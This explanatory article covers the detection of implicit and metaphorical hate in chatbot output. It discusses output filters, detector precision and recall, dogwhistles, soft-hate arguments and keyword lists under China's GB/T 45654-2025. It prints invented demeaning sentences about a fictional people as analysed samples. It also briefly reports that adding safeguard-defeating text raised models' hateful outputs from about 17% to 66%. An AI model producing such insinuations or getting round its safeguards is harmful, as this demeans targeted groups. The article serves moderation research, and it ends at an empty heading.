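# Detecting implicit and metaphorical hate and humiliation in AI-generated text

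## What is being detected, and where generated text is checked

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce text that demeans people. Software catches much of this text when it contains slurs or threats, but text that demeans by hint, comparison or polite argument is harder to catch. Attempts to detect it draw on the older field of social media moderation.

Suppose a manager asks a company's chatbot whether to consider a Velan (a member of an invented people) for finance director. The chatbot answers, "Velans are warm and loyal, and they make wonderful drivers." The answer contains no hostile words, so a search for forbidden words would find nothing. But any Velan who read the exchange would understand that the job is not for people like them. That meaning depends on the manager's question, because the answer alone reads as a compliment.

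### Hate speech and humiliation

The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* defines hate speech as any speech, writing or behaviour that attacks people, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of their religion, ethnicity, gender or some other part of their identity. "Pejorative" includes language that is merely contemptuous or demeaning, so the answer about the Velans qualifies. The Velans are its target group, the group that a remark attacks or demeans. The definition is not a legal one, and it covers more than the incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence that international human rights law prohibits. It excludes remarks about states, public officials and religious doctrines.

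A humiliating remark treats a person or group as having lower standing, whether or not it expresses hatred, and it can be friendly in tone. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) count flattery as demeaning when it reduces a group to a few attractive traits, as the chatbot's answer does. In *PclGPT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied a related kind of language, patronising remarks about vulnerable groups. These remarks express false sympathy, and earlier language models detected them poorly.

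Explicit hate uses openly hostile words, such as slurs, insults or threats. Implicit hate must be inferred from metaphor, irony, coded terms, stereotype or argument. In *Understanding Abuse*, Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017) compared this distinction to the difference between what a word denotes and what it has come to suggest. They combined it with a second distinction, between abuse of a particular person and abuse of a whole category of people. *Latent Hatred* (2021), which introduced a collection of tweets for studying implicit hate, likewise allows the victim to be a protected group or an individual. In an example from *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025), the speaker addresses one person but disparages everyone who shares that person's background: "Someone of your background must find this task challenging."

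Humiliation and hatred can also occur separately. "A good effort, for you", from a chatbot to a struggling student, humiliates the student but expresses no hatred of any group. The rumour that Velans secretly control the banks is hateful, though it hardly assigns them a low position. Profanity is weak evidence of either. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected texts about 34 identity groups from six language models and labelled them by hand, using the United Nations definition. Of the GPT-4 texts labelled not hateful, 53% contained profanity, compared with 17% for the older GPT-3.5. A swear word can intensify praise. It can also have no target, a case that *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020) separates from abuse of a person, entity or group. Under one definition in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026), offensive language violates human dignity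 only if it asserts or implies that a group is less than others.

Some researchers have given up the yes-or-no label. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, had 11,143 people rate 50,070 social media comments on ten separate questions. Insult, humiliation, status, dehumanisation and hate speech each had a question of their own. A statistical model then placed every comment on a single scale that runs from support for a group, through bias, hostility and dehumanisation, to calls for genocide:

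log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

Here p_k is the probability that a rater picks answer k, where higher answers are more hostile. The comment's hatefulness is θ, the question's difficulty is δ, the rater's personal threshold is α, and τ_k is the height of the step from one answer to the next. Humiliation and hate speech thus have different difficulties on the same scale, and these depend partly on who rates. When Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) built the scale from the ratings of nine language models in *Rating the Raters*, the difficulty of "hate speech" was lower than it had been with human raters, and that of "dehumanize" was higher.

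### Four places to check

A provider can first check the training data, the text from which a model learns. Shen and colleagues report that Google used its comment-scoring service Perspective to remove hate speech from training sets. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is a Chinese national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. It sets requirements for training data, models and safety measures, although CSET considers it unclear how far anyone can enforce the stricter ones. Checking training data may make a demeaning answer less likely, but the model will still compose new sentences that no one has checked. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* also points out that a search for known abusive words fails to gather implicit abuse. A filter that relies on the same words would leave that abuse in the data.

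The next place to check is the user's prompt. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes classification models that run on both the prompt and the answer in Azure OpenAI, a cloud service. The default threshold for hate is medium severity. According to Microsoft, when a text exceeds that threshold, the service blocks the request and returns an error that names the category. A prompt check can stop a request for a tirade against the Velans before the model generates any text, but it can't help with the manager's question, because the question itself is legitimate.

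An output filter is any check applied to the model's answer before the user sees it, and it is the first check to cover the words the user will read. If the filter receives only the answer, however, it has just a sentence about loyal people who drive well to assess. Waseem and colleagues describe a similar case among human posts, in which a comment praising someone's intelligence was a sarcastic response to a beauty-pageant contestant's poor answer. A filter has to process the prompt and the answer together to catch such cases, because filtering them separately does not solve the problem.

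Context can also show that a text is harmless. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (Brook and Markov, 2025) cites an experiment by Menini and colleagues in which the share of posts that annotators labelled abusive fell from 18% to 10% when they were given the surrounding conversation. So checking an answer without the question can lead to flagging harmless text as well as missing abusive text.

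Finally, the provider or an outside auditor can sample conversations afterwards, though by then users have already read the answers. The Chinese standards require procedures for sampling outputs, according to a December 2025 summary by CSET. Reviewers at this stage can read question and answer together and compare answers across many users. One suggestion that a Velan might enjoy driving could be an accident. If the chatbot recommends driving to hundreds of Velans and management to everyone else with the same qualifications, that is a pattern reviewers could not have found by inspecting single answers.

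### Detectors and their errors

Detectors fall into three families. One, the keyword filter, flags a text when it contains a word or phrase from a fixed list. It is fast and easy to inspect, but it misses anything not on the list.

A classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns a text to a category such as hateful or not hateful. Common detectors learned the difference from examples that people labelled, and their mistakes are partly due to gaps in those examples.

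A guard model is a language model trained to judge whether a prompt or an answer breaks a written safety policy. A general-purpose language model can do similar work if the operator puts judging instructions in its prompt.

Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, tried the last arrangement. They had GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, judge the 7,838 texts that Shen and colleagues had labelled by hand. Their results give these counts:

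| Human label | Flagged as hateful | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hateful | 3,342 | 299 | 3,641 |
| Not hateful | 748 | 3,449 | 4,197 |

The "not flagged" column includes 48 texts for which GPT-5-mini returned "not applicable".

Recall is the share of hateful texts that a detector flags. GPT-5-mini flagged 3,342 out of 3,641, so its recall was 0.918. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are hateful. GPT-5-mini flagged 4,090 texts in total, so its precision was 3,342 out of 4,090, or 0.817. The other 748 were false alarms, or harmless texts flagged as hateful. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.865 here. It runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when both are high. Many papers report a "macro" F1, which averages the F1 scores for the hateful and harmless classes, so it is not directly comparable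 with the F1 for the hateful class alone.

Precision depends heavily on how common hate is in the material. Nearly half of the texts in the table are hateful. If only one answer in a thousand were hateful and the detector had the same error rates, then among 100,000 answers it would catch about 92 of the 100 hateful ones and wrongly flag about 17,800 others. Recall would be unchanged, but precision would drop to about half of one per cent.

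A detector can have high recall overall and still miss all implicit hate, because recall is averaged over every hateful text in the test. If nine in ten of those texts contain a slur, a detector that finds every slur and misses every metaphor will still score 0.9.

### When the author is a model

Machine authorship first changes the volume of hateful text. Shen and colleagues describe GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a notoriously racist message board. Bots running it published 15,000 posts there in one day, around a tenth of the board's posts that day. Becker and colleagues add that language models now make such text fluent as well as cheap to produce, although some of the smaller models they tested still sometimes wrote nonsense.

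The generated text also depends on what the user typed. Becker and colleagues gave nine models the same simple requests about 34 identity groups. Excluding refusals, about 17% of answers were hateful when the requests stood alone, and about 66% were when the researchers added text designed to defeat the models' safeguards. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4, GPT-OSS and GPT-5-nano, produced no hateful answers under either condition. This is real progress on requests of this sort, but it is weak evidence about implicit hate, because some users, such as a manager with a hiring question, ask for nothing hostile, and because GPT-5-mini, whose errors appear in the table above, assigned almost all the labels.

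A reader who is unsure what a person intended can ask or look at the person's other posts. Waseem and colleagues recommended that detectors use information about the people involved when the words alone are insufficient. For a chatbot's answer, a detector can consider the user, but there is no author in the usual sense.

Philosophers disagree about whether the output of language models has meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that speakers' intentions determine what a sentence means on a given occasion. For example, "A bat is stuck in the window" is about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, depending on which the speaker had in mind. They argue that language models have no such intentions, so nothing makes one reading of their output the correct one. On this view, the output is strictly speaking meaningless, even if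 readers can learn from it.

Stone and Stojnić (2026) argue in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that the conventions of a language fix meaning for both people and machines. They point to sentences in which a convention overrides a speaker's obvious intention. In "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her", readers take "her" as a botched reference to Reagan, even when they know the speaker meant Thatcher. On this account, a chatbot's sentence has its ordinary English meaning, and critics can judge it by that meaning without assuming that the chatbot has a mind.

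The second view is easier to use in moderation because a reviewer can judge the answer about the Velans by what its words convey after that question. Irony is still hard to judge. "Another triumph of Velan engineering" might praise a bridge or mock it, and if the conversation does not settle which, appealing to what the chatbot meant will not settle it either. Corvi and colleagues make a practical distinction between classifying what an output does, such as demeaning a group, and studying its effects on people's beliefs and feelings.

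Researchers use several kinds of evidence to answer different questions about detectors. Analysis of language and compliance rules can explain why a word list misses a remark, but not how often such remarks occur. Researchers use labelled human posts to measure recall and precision on the kind of writing most classifiers were trained on, and labelled model output to test whether those figures also hold for generated text. To find out what a detector responds to, they can change a text's wording while keeping its hostile view, then see whether the classification changes. Observation of chatbots and moderation services in public use reveals failures that no one designed a test for, but usually not how many answers caused no problems. Studies of human judgement are relevant to all these measurements, because a detector's measured recall is only as reliable as the labels people gave the texts.

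## How a sentence demeans a group without a hostile word

Six of the following sentences attack or demean the Velans. A Velan speaks the seventh, which does neither.

| | Device | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| A | Open statement | "I hate Velans." |
| B | Metaphor | "Since the Velans came, the garden needs weeding." |
| C | Irony | "Lock the door? With Velan neighbours? Why ever would you." |
| D | Coded reference | "Our friends from the river have been round again." |
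| E | Argument | "A town may protect itself from people who raise crime. Velans raise crime." |
| F | Humiliating praise | "For a Velan, she writes almost like an educated person." |
| G | Report by a target | "He called us vermin, and I cried." |

A reader may have to add something to the literal meaning of a sentence to reach its hostile meaning. The more the reader has to add, the more the speaker can usually deny afterwards.

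The hatred in "I hate Velans" is explicit, so readers have nothing to infer, and the speaker can hardly deny it except by claiming to have been joking. Like the rumour about the banks, the sentence expresses hatred without presenting Velans as lower in standing.

"He called us vermin, and I cried" contains the most offensive noun in the table but is harmless. Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. The man used "vermin" to describe Velans, while the speaker mentions it to report what he said, and "us" shows that the speaker is one of the people he insulted. Anyone who sorted the table by vocabulary would group this complaint with "I hate Velans" and pass every sentence between them.

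### Metaphor

A landlady whose Velan tenants never touch the flower beds might say "Since the Velans came, the garden needs weeding" and mean it literally. In an argument about immigration, where nobody is discussing an actual garden, the listener quickly takes the sentence to mean that the Velans are weeds and should be removed.

*The Metaphorical Structure of the Human Conceptual System* (Lakoff and Johnson, 1980) describes a metaphor as a partial mapping, in which part of the structure of one concept, the source domain, carries over to another, the target domain. In "time is money", for example, money is a limited resource, so people who think of time as money also think of time as limited, and they speak of spending, budgeting and wasting it. In the weeding remark, the source domain is gardening and the target domain is the life of the town. The garden stands for the town, the gardener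 for its older residents, the weeds for the Velans, and weeding for getting rid of them. The speaker never says that the Velans are the weeds, but the listener works it out because nothing else in the sentence could fill that role.

The harm of comparing the Velans to weeds lies mostly in the inferences that come with the comparison. Gardeners remove weeds without asking whether a particular weed has done any damage, try to get the root, and expect to do it again next month. A listener who accepts the comparison has accepted much of this about the Velans and now sees expelling them as routine maintenance, although the speaker proposed nothing.

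Readers apply only some traits of weeds to the Velans. They don't conclude, for example, that Velans are green. Lakoff and Johnson hold that any single metaphor leaves out more of a concept than it brings out, and this one leaves out what a decent person would want to consider before expelling anybody, such as the Velans' jobs, leases and children. Calling the Velans weeds also condemns them without giving a reason, because a weed is any plant the gardener doesn't want, whatever its botanical family.

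Lakoff and Johnson conclude that no dictionary of individual words and phrases could define the abstract concepts that people understand through metaphor. They were writing about the mind, but their conclusion also suggests why hostile metaphors are hard to detect by vocabulary. Plant words that can demean a group also appear in Lakoff and Johnson's list of harmless expressions, such as a "budding" theory or an idea that comes "to fruition". Lakoff (1993) describes metaphor more generally as a way of thinking about one domain in terms of another, and the wording as only its expression. Two sentences can therefore use the same hostile metaphor without sharing a noun. Lakoff and Johnson also expect most metaphors to depend on the activities of a particular culture, so a reader from a culture without ornamental gardens may miss an insult based on gardening.

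If challenged, the speaker can retreat to horticulture. How convincing that is depends on whether there is a garden.

### Irony

Taken literally, the remark about locking the door is reassuring, but a listener may hear it as a warning. The philosopher Paul Grice described the reasoning involved. Listeners assume that a speaker is trying to be truthful and relevant. When the literal meaning would break that assumption, they look for another meaning, which Grice called an implicature. Most people lock their doors wherever they live, so the speaker's astonishment at the idea is hardly sincere. Mentioning that the neighbours are Velans would also be pointless unless it had some bearing on locks. Both the astonishment and the mention of Velans make sense if the speaker means that Velans steal.

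A speaker can withdraw an implicature without self-contradiction, for example by adding, "No, I mean it, they're the most honest people in the street." In a town where Velans were famous for honesty, the original words would be a compliment. The hostile meaning therefore depends on a stereotype that appears nowhere in the text. But the listener doesn't need to know the stereotype beforehand. A newcomer who notices the sarcasm can infer from the joke what local people think of Velans.

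In *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language*, Jennifer Saul (2018) borrows Elisabeth Camp's term "insinuation" for such remarks. A speaker insinuates a claim when she communicates it and wants the listener to recognise it, but is not prepared to admit to it. If asked "Are you calling them thieves?", she can truthfully answer "I never mentioned theft".

### Coded reference

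Suppose the Velans settled along a river, and some of their neighbours have taken to calling them "our friends from the river" when something goes missing. Those neighbours would understand "Our friends from the river have been round again" as an accusation of theft, while readers who don't know how the phrase is used would take it as news of a pleasant visit.

A coded term, or dogwhistle, is a word or phrase that sounds harmless to most readers but carries a hostile meaning for some. In *Dogwhistles* (Oxford University Press, 2024), Saul calls a dogwhistle that sends a clear message to people in the know an "overt code". She adopts a stricter definition from the linguist Kimberly Witten, which requires the speaker to intend both meanings and conceal one from the general audience. In her best-known example, which is not hateful, US president George W. Bush spoke in 2003 of the "wonder-working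 power" in the goodness of the American people. Most of the audience heard ordinary speechwriting, while fundamentalist Christians recognised a favourite phrase for the power of Christ.

Saul finds two messages that such listeners might have taken from the phrase. They might have translated it as "the power of Christ", or they might have noticed that Bush spoke as they did and concluded that he was one of them. Henderson and McCready, in *Signaling without Saying*, build their theory on the second message. They argue that a dogwhistle mainly has social meaning, which is what a choice of words conveys about the speaker. Listeners who know the code recognise what sort of person talks this way, and can infer the hidden content from that.

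The two accounts differ on whether dogwhistles are implicatures. Saul thinks it plausible that some overt ones are. For example, Bush used to declare his opposition to the Dred Scott decision, an 1857 ruling that no black person could be a US citizen. Since practically everyone opposes that ruling, a listener could reason that he must be conveying something else, and opponents of abortion, who often cite the case, would know what. Henderson and McCready reject the standard treatment of dogwhistles as implicatures, and they also deny that dogwhistles work like slurs. The river remark supports their view. It isn't odd enough to make a listener look for a hidden meaning, and a stranger who reasons flawlessly will still miss that meaning without the local knowledge it depends on.

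Some dogwhistles influence people who never notice them. Saul calls these covert, and describes an experiment by Hurwitz and Peffley (2005) on the American phrase "inner city". They asked people whether they would rather spend money on prisons for "violent criminals" or on programmes against poverty. They asked a randomly chosen group about "violent inner city criminals" instead. Without the added phrase, people's racial attitudes, measured beforehand, were unrelated to their answers. With it, people who held negative stereotypes of black Americans leaned towards prisons, and people who didn't leaned towards the programmes. Saul concludes that such a phrase causes people's existing attitudes to affect their answer to a question they would otherwise not have influenced, without communicating any particular claim.

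This makes covert dogwhistles harder to define than the river code. A moderator who learns the river code can write down what it means, but cannot do the same for "inner city", which also has an ordinary use in town planning. Saul reports similar results for political advertisements about "wasteful" government spending, even when the pictures did not show anyone's race. But in the research she reviews, the effect faded once someone raised the subject of race openly, presumably because most voters did not want to think of themselves as racist.

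### Argument

Soft hate is argument that starts from widely shared values and leads the reader to a discriminatory conclusion without openly abusive words. The remark about crime is a typical case. *SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026), a set of test texts for moderation systems, analyses such arguments with the Argumentum Model of Topics. This theory describes how everyday reasoning connects what people state to what they want others to conclude. Under this theory, the argument about the Velans has the following parts.

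| Part | Content | Stated? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared value (endoxon) | A town may protect itself from people who raise crime. | Yes |
| Claim (datum) | Velans raise crime. | Yes |
| Premise | The town may protect itself from Velans. | No |
| Rule (maxim) | If a group threatens a community, the community should remove it. | No |
| Conclusion (standpoint) | The town should expel the Velans. | No |

The reasoning takes two steps:

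shared value + claim → premise

premise + rule → conclusion

The rule belongs to a broader pattern of thought, called a locus in the model, that leads from harm to sanction. The arrows show defeasible inferences: each step is plausible in general, but new information can overturn it.

Much of this argument can be challenged. The shared value concerns people who raise crime, whom most listeners will imagine as burglars, but the claim covers Velans in general, including a Velan baker and her baby. The claim is also too vague to refute with counterexamples. If a critic points to a thousand law-abiding Velans, the speaker can correctly reply that nobody said "all". The hidden rule is even weaker, since towns usually protect themselves with police officers and street lights, but nobody disputes it because the speaker leaves it unstated.

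Su and colleagues explain the appeal of these arguments with relevance theory, which treats an inference as more attractive the more it yields and the less effort it takes:

relevance ∝ effect / effort

A familiar value makes the conclusion seem important, and a familiar stereotype makes it easy to reach. This is a sensible account of why soft hate might persuade people, but it is not evidence that soft hate does, because neither importance nor ease can be observed directly and both are estimated with language models.

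The speaker can deny less here than the gardener could, because "Velans raise crime" is stated outright and anyone may ask for the figures. The speaker can still disown the conclusion by saying, "I stated a principle and a fact. Who mentioned expelling anybody?" A criminologist might publish the same claim about crime without intending that conclusion, so a rule against every unfavourable statement about a group would suppress legitimate research. Moderators therefore have to consider what conclusion the argument leads to.

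### Humiliating praise

A teacher who says, "For a Velan, she writes almost like an educated person", may well mean it kindly. "Almost" weakens the compliment, but "for a Velan" does more harm because it presupposes that Velans write worse than other people. A speaker takes a presupposition for granted instead of asserting it, and it remains when the sentence becomes a question. "Does she write well, for a Velan?" still assumes a lower standard for Velans.

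To object, a listener has to interrupt the conversation and dispute something nobody asserted. Saul gives the example of a man who remarks, "Yes, my wife and I like to do that." If no one protests, everybody can go on talking as though he has a wife. The philosophers Rae Langton and Mary Kate McGowan argue that hateful remarks can similarly change what people in a conversation treat as true or acceptable. Saul doubts that this happens often with open racism, since listeners who believe in equality will be uncomfortable and distance themselves even if they keep quiet. Praise gives listeners much less reason for discomfort, so her doubt applies less to it.

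The teacher can sincerely deny any ill will, but would find it harder to deny holding Velans to a low standard, because "for a Velan" would otherwise have no purpose in the sentence.

The teacher's remark could be humiliating even if the teacher feels no hatred. Margalit (2020), in *Upokorzenie*, a Polish translation of a chapter from his 1996 book *The Decent Society*, defines humiliation as any behaviour or condition that gives a person a sound reason to consider their self-respect injured. Whether the reason is sound doesn't depend on what the person feels. People have good reason to fear a tiger on the loose and none to fear an ordinary fly, whatever they feel. By this standard, the teacher's praise could humiliate the writer even if the writer was delighted by it.

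It is not obvious that the teacher's praise humiliates the writer. Lukes (1997), in *Humiliation and the Politics of Identity*, quotes Margalit's three senses of humiliation: treating people as beasts, machines or subhumans; acting in ways that show or cause a loss of basic control; and rejecting someone from the human family. The praise fits none of them neatly. Margalit also separates self-respect, which everyone deserves equally, from self-esteem and social honour, which come in ranks, as skill at writing does. On a strict reading, the teacher has only insulted the writer's ability, unless "for a Velan" also conveys that her people are a lesser sort of human being. Margalit's *Decent equality and freedom* (1997) leaves room for that reading, because it holds that the humiliation in unequal treatment depends partly on what the treatment communicates and symbolises.

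Lukes objects that appealing to "sound reason" doesn't solve the problem. Easy cases need no theory, and in disputed ones somebody still has to decide whose interpretation is sound. Margalit recommends a presumption in favour of the interpretation that vulnerable minorities themselves give, which Lukes finds insufficient. Lukes prefers a narrower idea, ascriptive humiliation, in which people with power mistreat others for what they are rather than what they do. This fits the teacher's remark much better, because the writer wrote well and the teacher judged her work by what she is. But Lukes's idea applies only where one side systematically holds power over the other, so the same words between two equals might only be rude.

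The psychologist Nick Haslam distinguishes two forms of dehumanisation. In the animalistic form, people deny others the qualities that separate humans from animals, such as refinement, reason and self-control. In the mechanistic form, they deny others the qualities that separate humans from machines, which are warmth, emotion and individuality. "Vermin" is a plain case of the animalistic form. The teacher's praise is a faint one, since it implies that a Velan can approach education but not quite reach it. The praise also has a trace of the mechanistic form, because it presents the writer as a specimen of her kind. The remark would thus count as a wrong under Haslam's scheme even where it might not in Margalit's strictest sense, though calling it dehumanisation without qualification would put it in the same class as "vermin", which seems excessive.

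Other writers start from the recipient's experience. *Humiliation, dignity and self-respect* criticises philosophers for explaining humiliation through human dignity and losing touch with psychological reality. According to *The Theory of Humiliation*, even well-meant help can humiliate, and sometimes only the recipient, or only a third party, regards it as humiliation. The choice between these accounts affects what annotators are doing when they label the teacher's remark. If humiliation is a feeling, they are predicting how the writer would react, and a Velan annotator may well predict better. If it requires a sound reason, they are making a judgement that they can defend or give up in argument.

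### Text without a speaker

Some hold that speech is hateful only if the speaker intends to stir up hatred, or, in another version, only if the words are likely to do so. Either definition would exclude much of what this section describes. Such a definition has obvious appeal in law, where it would be absurd to punish someone for a clumsy compliment.

If hatefulness depends on intention and a chatbot has no intentions, nothing it produces is hateful in itself. Hatred can enter only through people, such as a user who orders a tirade or someone who posts the result. A chatbot that praised a student's essay in the teacher's words would therefore not count as hateful. Defenders of this view can call the praise discriminatory or harmful instead, but the company running the chatbot still has to find such answers, whatever they are called.

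If likely effect is the test, the absence of a speaker hardly matters, because a text can influence readers whatever produced it. But effects differ from reader to reader. "Inner city" moved people in opposite directions depending on the attitudes they already had. An output filter can also only predict the effect from the wording, the conversation and the probable audience, which requires most of the analysis of meaning that the effect test seemed to make unnecessary.

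Saul's work on unintentional dogwhistles suggests a better way to treat text without a speaker. In the 1988 US presidential campaign, an advertisement for George H. W. Bush told the story of Willie Horton, a black prisoner who committed a rape and a stabbing while on leave from prison. The advertisement never mentioned race but showed his photograph. Television producers repeatedly replayed it in reports on crime and negative campaigning, usually spreading its effect without meaning to. Saul considers treating the people who devised a dogwhistle as the real speakers whenever others repeat it. She decides against this because it excuses people who repeat dogwhistles too easily, when they ought to pay attention to the effects of their words.

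That reason does not carry over to a chatbot, which nobody can usefully hold to account. The people who first devised the code may be unknown, and they had no part in the chatbot's answer, so it makes more sense to hold responsible those who trained and deployed the model. Margalit holds that only people can humiliate, though they need not intend to, and that circumstances can humiliate when they result from what people did or failed to do. On this view, Richard III had every reason to weep over a deformity that came from nature, but no sound reason to feel humiliated by it. A chatbot's remark about Velans does result from what people did, because they chose the training data and decided which answers to check.

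These sentences differ in what a checker needs to judge them well. With access to the conversation, common knowledge about weeds and door locks is enough for the metaphor and the irony. The river remark requires local knowledge, and the argument about crime requires the checker to fill in its missing steps. These examples are invented, so they don't show how often chatbots produce such sentences.

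## Keyword lists in compliance rules, and why they miss indirect hate

A keyword filter works in three steps. The program first normalises the text, for example by putting everything in lower case and reducing "Velans" to "Velan", so that trivial differences don't prevent a match. It then compares the text with the entries on its list. If an entry matches, the program blocks the answer, replaces the matched word or the whole answer, or sends the text to a person for review, depending on the operator's settings.

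The matching step is a simple function of the text x:

f(x) = 1 if and only if x contains a list entry; otherwise f(x) = 0

If "contains" means that a keyword's string of letters appears anywhere in the text, the entry "hate" flags the word "whatever". An English filter can avoid this by matching whole words. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program must first work out where each word begins and ends.

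A keyword list flags any text that contains one of its entries, so adding words to a flagged text can never clear it. A list that includes "vermin" will flag "He called us vermin, and I cried" whatever the context. Adding entries to a list can never reduce the number of false alarms, because the longer list flags everything the shorter one did. An operator who adds entries to increase recall therefore has to risk more false alarms, although the risk is small for some words.

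### What China's standard asks for

The Chinese national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025, specifies how large a keyword list should be. It names 31 safety risks in five groups. An appendix describes a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries, which the provider updates at least weekly, and a bank of at least 2,000 questions for testing the model. CSET's translation gives the minimums as follows.

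| Group of risks | Number of risks | Keywords per risk | Keywords in total | Test questions per risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Violations of "socialist core values", including promotion of ethnic hatred | 8 | 200 | 1,600 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 100 | 900 | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | none | none | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights, including defamation | 7 | none | none | 20 |
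| Failures in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | none | none | 20 |

The minimums for individual risks add up to 2,500 keywords, so a provider can choose the subjects of the other 7,500. A library with 100 entries on ethnic discrimination and several thousand on subversion would meet the numerical requirements. The nine kinds of discrimination include ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation and health, so remarks about Velans fall within the standard's scope.

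A remark that humiliates one person without referring to a group fits less easily into the rules' risk categories. The closest are defamation of a person's reputation and of their honour, and neither has a minimum number of keywords. That may be sensible, since few words are specific to defamation. For example, "A good effort, for you" contains no words that would be useful on a keyword list.

The standard calls for classifiers that cover all 31 risks, in addition to keyword lists. It names keywords, classifiers and manual spot checks as ways to filter training data. Providers are to use keywords, classifiers and other means to check what users type, and to suspend service to people who repeatedly enter prohibited material. The standard most clearly uses a word list to screen a model's answers when the model runs on the user's own device, such as a phone. In that case, a security module has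 to review the answers with "technologies such as keyword libraries" and update the library when the device is online.

To test a model's output, the provider draws at least 1,000 questions at random from the bank and has people judge the answers. It also checks answers to at least 1,000 questions by technical means, such as keywords and classifiers. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The test applies to the model's output before any filter changes it.

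GB/T 45654-2025 is a recommended standard, as the "T" in its number indicates, and the appendices with the keyword figures are "for reference". It still matters in practice because its drafters intended it to support the registration, testing and evaluation of AI services. The binding duties come from instruments such as the Cybersecurity Law and the interim rules on generative AI. The regulator in Chongqing cited both when it formally warned a site whose chat function had produced prohibited material and whose operator had not set up the required moderation system, according to MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025). A companion standard on training data also sets a minimum of 10,000 keywords and calls for a classifier that covers every listed risk, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Data Security Specifications for Generative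 Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standards*.

An earlier version of the British regulator Ofcom's *Illegal content codes of practice for search services* also relied on a list. It recommended that large search engines show a warning when someone searches for child sexual abuse material. An expert was to maintain the list of search terms, and the provider was to make sure it was updated and secure. The code ruled out warnings for terms that do not relate to such material on their face, which reduces false alarms by leaving coded terms off the list. The measure covered search requests, not hate speech or the answers of language models.

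In SCL's *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures* (2025), the lawyer Graham Smith recounts that Ofcom also consulted on detecting fraud with "fuzzy" keyword matching, which accepts near matches, but left it out of the code it completed in December 2024. Smith doubts that automated detection in general can judge legality from a post alone, because for many offences the deciding facts are not on the platform.

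### A small list and seven sentences

A list with two entries, "hate" and "vermin", flags two of the seven sentences about Velans in the previous section, A ("I hate Velans") and G ("He called us vermin, and I cried"). Six of the seven are hateful or demeaning, and the list finds only A, so its recall is 1/6. Its other flag, G, is wrong, so its precision is 1/2. The F1 score is 0.25.

An operator who notices the metaphor in B might add "weeding" to the keyword list. Another might build the list from the word that most of the sentences share.

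| List | Sentences flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| "hate", "vermin" | A, G | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| "hate", "vermin", "weeding" | A, B, G | 2/6 | 2/3 |
| "Velan" | A, B, C, E, F | 5/6 | 5/5 |

Adding "weeding" seems to improve both figures, but only because nobody in the table is talking about a garden. If the chatbot also gives k harmless answers that mention weeding, the precision of the three-word list is

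2 / (3 + k)

A single gardening answer brings the precision back to 1/2. If there are 500 such answers in a week, the list blocks them all and its precision is 2/503, or about 0.4%. It catches one more hateful sentence. It would still miss a neighbour's remark about the Velans, "Pull them out before they spread", which uses the same metaphor without the word.

The list that contains only "Velan" has by far the best scores in the table. However, it misses the river code, and it passes the complaint about "vermin" only because the speaker said "us". It would also stop a chatbot from ever naming the people the filter was supposed to protect, even in recipes, history or the news that a Velan had won a prize.

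### Why a better list doesn't solve the problem

The operator could not have fixed the problem with "weeding" by choosing a different word. Suppose every word in a hateful text also occurs in harmless texts. A list of single words flags the hateful text only if it contains one of those words, and it then also flags the harmless texts that contain that word.

The cost depends on how common w is. If p(w) is the share of harmless answers that contain w, the list's false-alarm rate is at least p(w). The operator can keep this cost low by choosing the rarest word in h, but cannot avoid it:

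false-alarm rate ≥ the smallest p(w) among the words of h

Lists work tolerably well against slurs because the smallest p(w) for a slur is close to zero. Few harmless answers contain one, apart from reports such as G, quotations, and the speech of people who have reclaimed the word. In "Our friends from the river have been round again", the rarest word is probably "river", and an operator who lists it will also block harmless answers about the Thames.

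Lists can hold phrases as well as single words. "Friends from the river" occurs in far fewer harmless texts than "river", so it causes fewer false alarms, but it also matches fewer ways of making the same remark. Listing a whole hateful sentence would make false alarms very rare but catch only that sentence. Variations soon outnumber the entries on any list. If five words in a sentence each have ten possible substitutes, replacing all five gives 100,000 versions, ten times the minimum size of the Chinese keyword library.

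Phrase entries therefore help only with phrases that someone already knows. They suit coded terms better than other kinds of implicit hate, because a code has to stay fairly constant for listeners to recognise it. Irony and argument need no fixed wording, so a language model can put the argument about Velans and crime in new words for every user who asks about housing policy.

Even a checker that could recognise every phrase in the language would have another limit, because whether a reply is demeaning can depend on the conversation. Suppose the chatbot tells the manager who was considering a Velan for finance director, "A driving job would be the best fit." That reply is demeaning, but the same words would be helpful to a user whose brother has just got his lorry licence.

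Any check that receives only the answer gets the same input in both cases, so it must return the same result and be wrong in one of them. If a share p of the occurrences of an answer are demeaning, the check's error rate on that answer is at least the smaller of p and 1 − p. This limit holds however the check works, so it applies to classifiers and guard models of any size as well as to keyword lists.

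### A moderation service that depends on slurs

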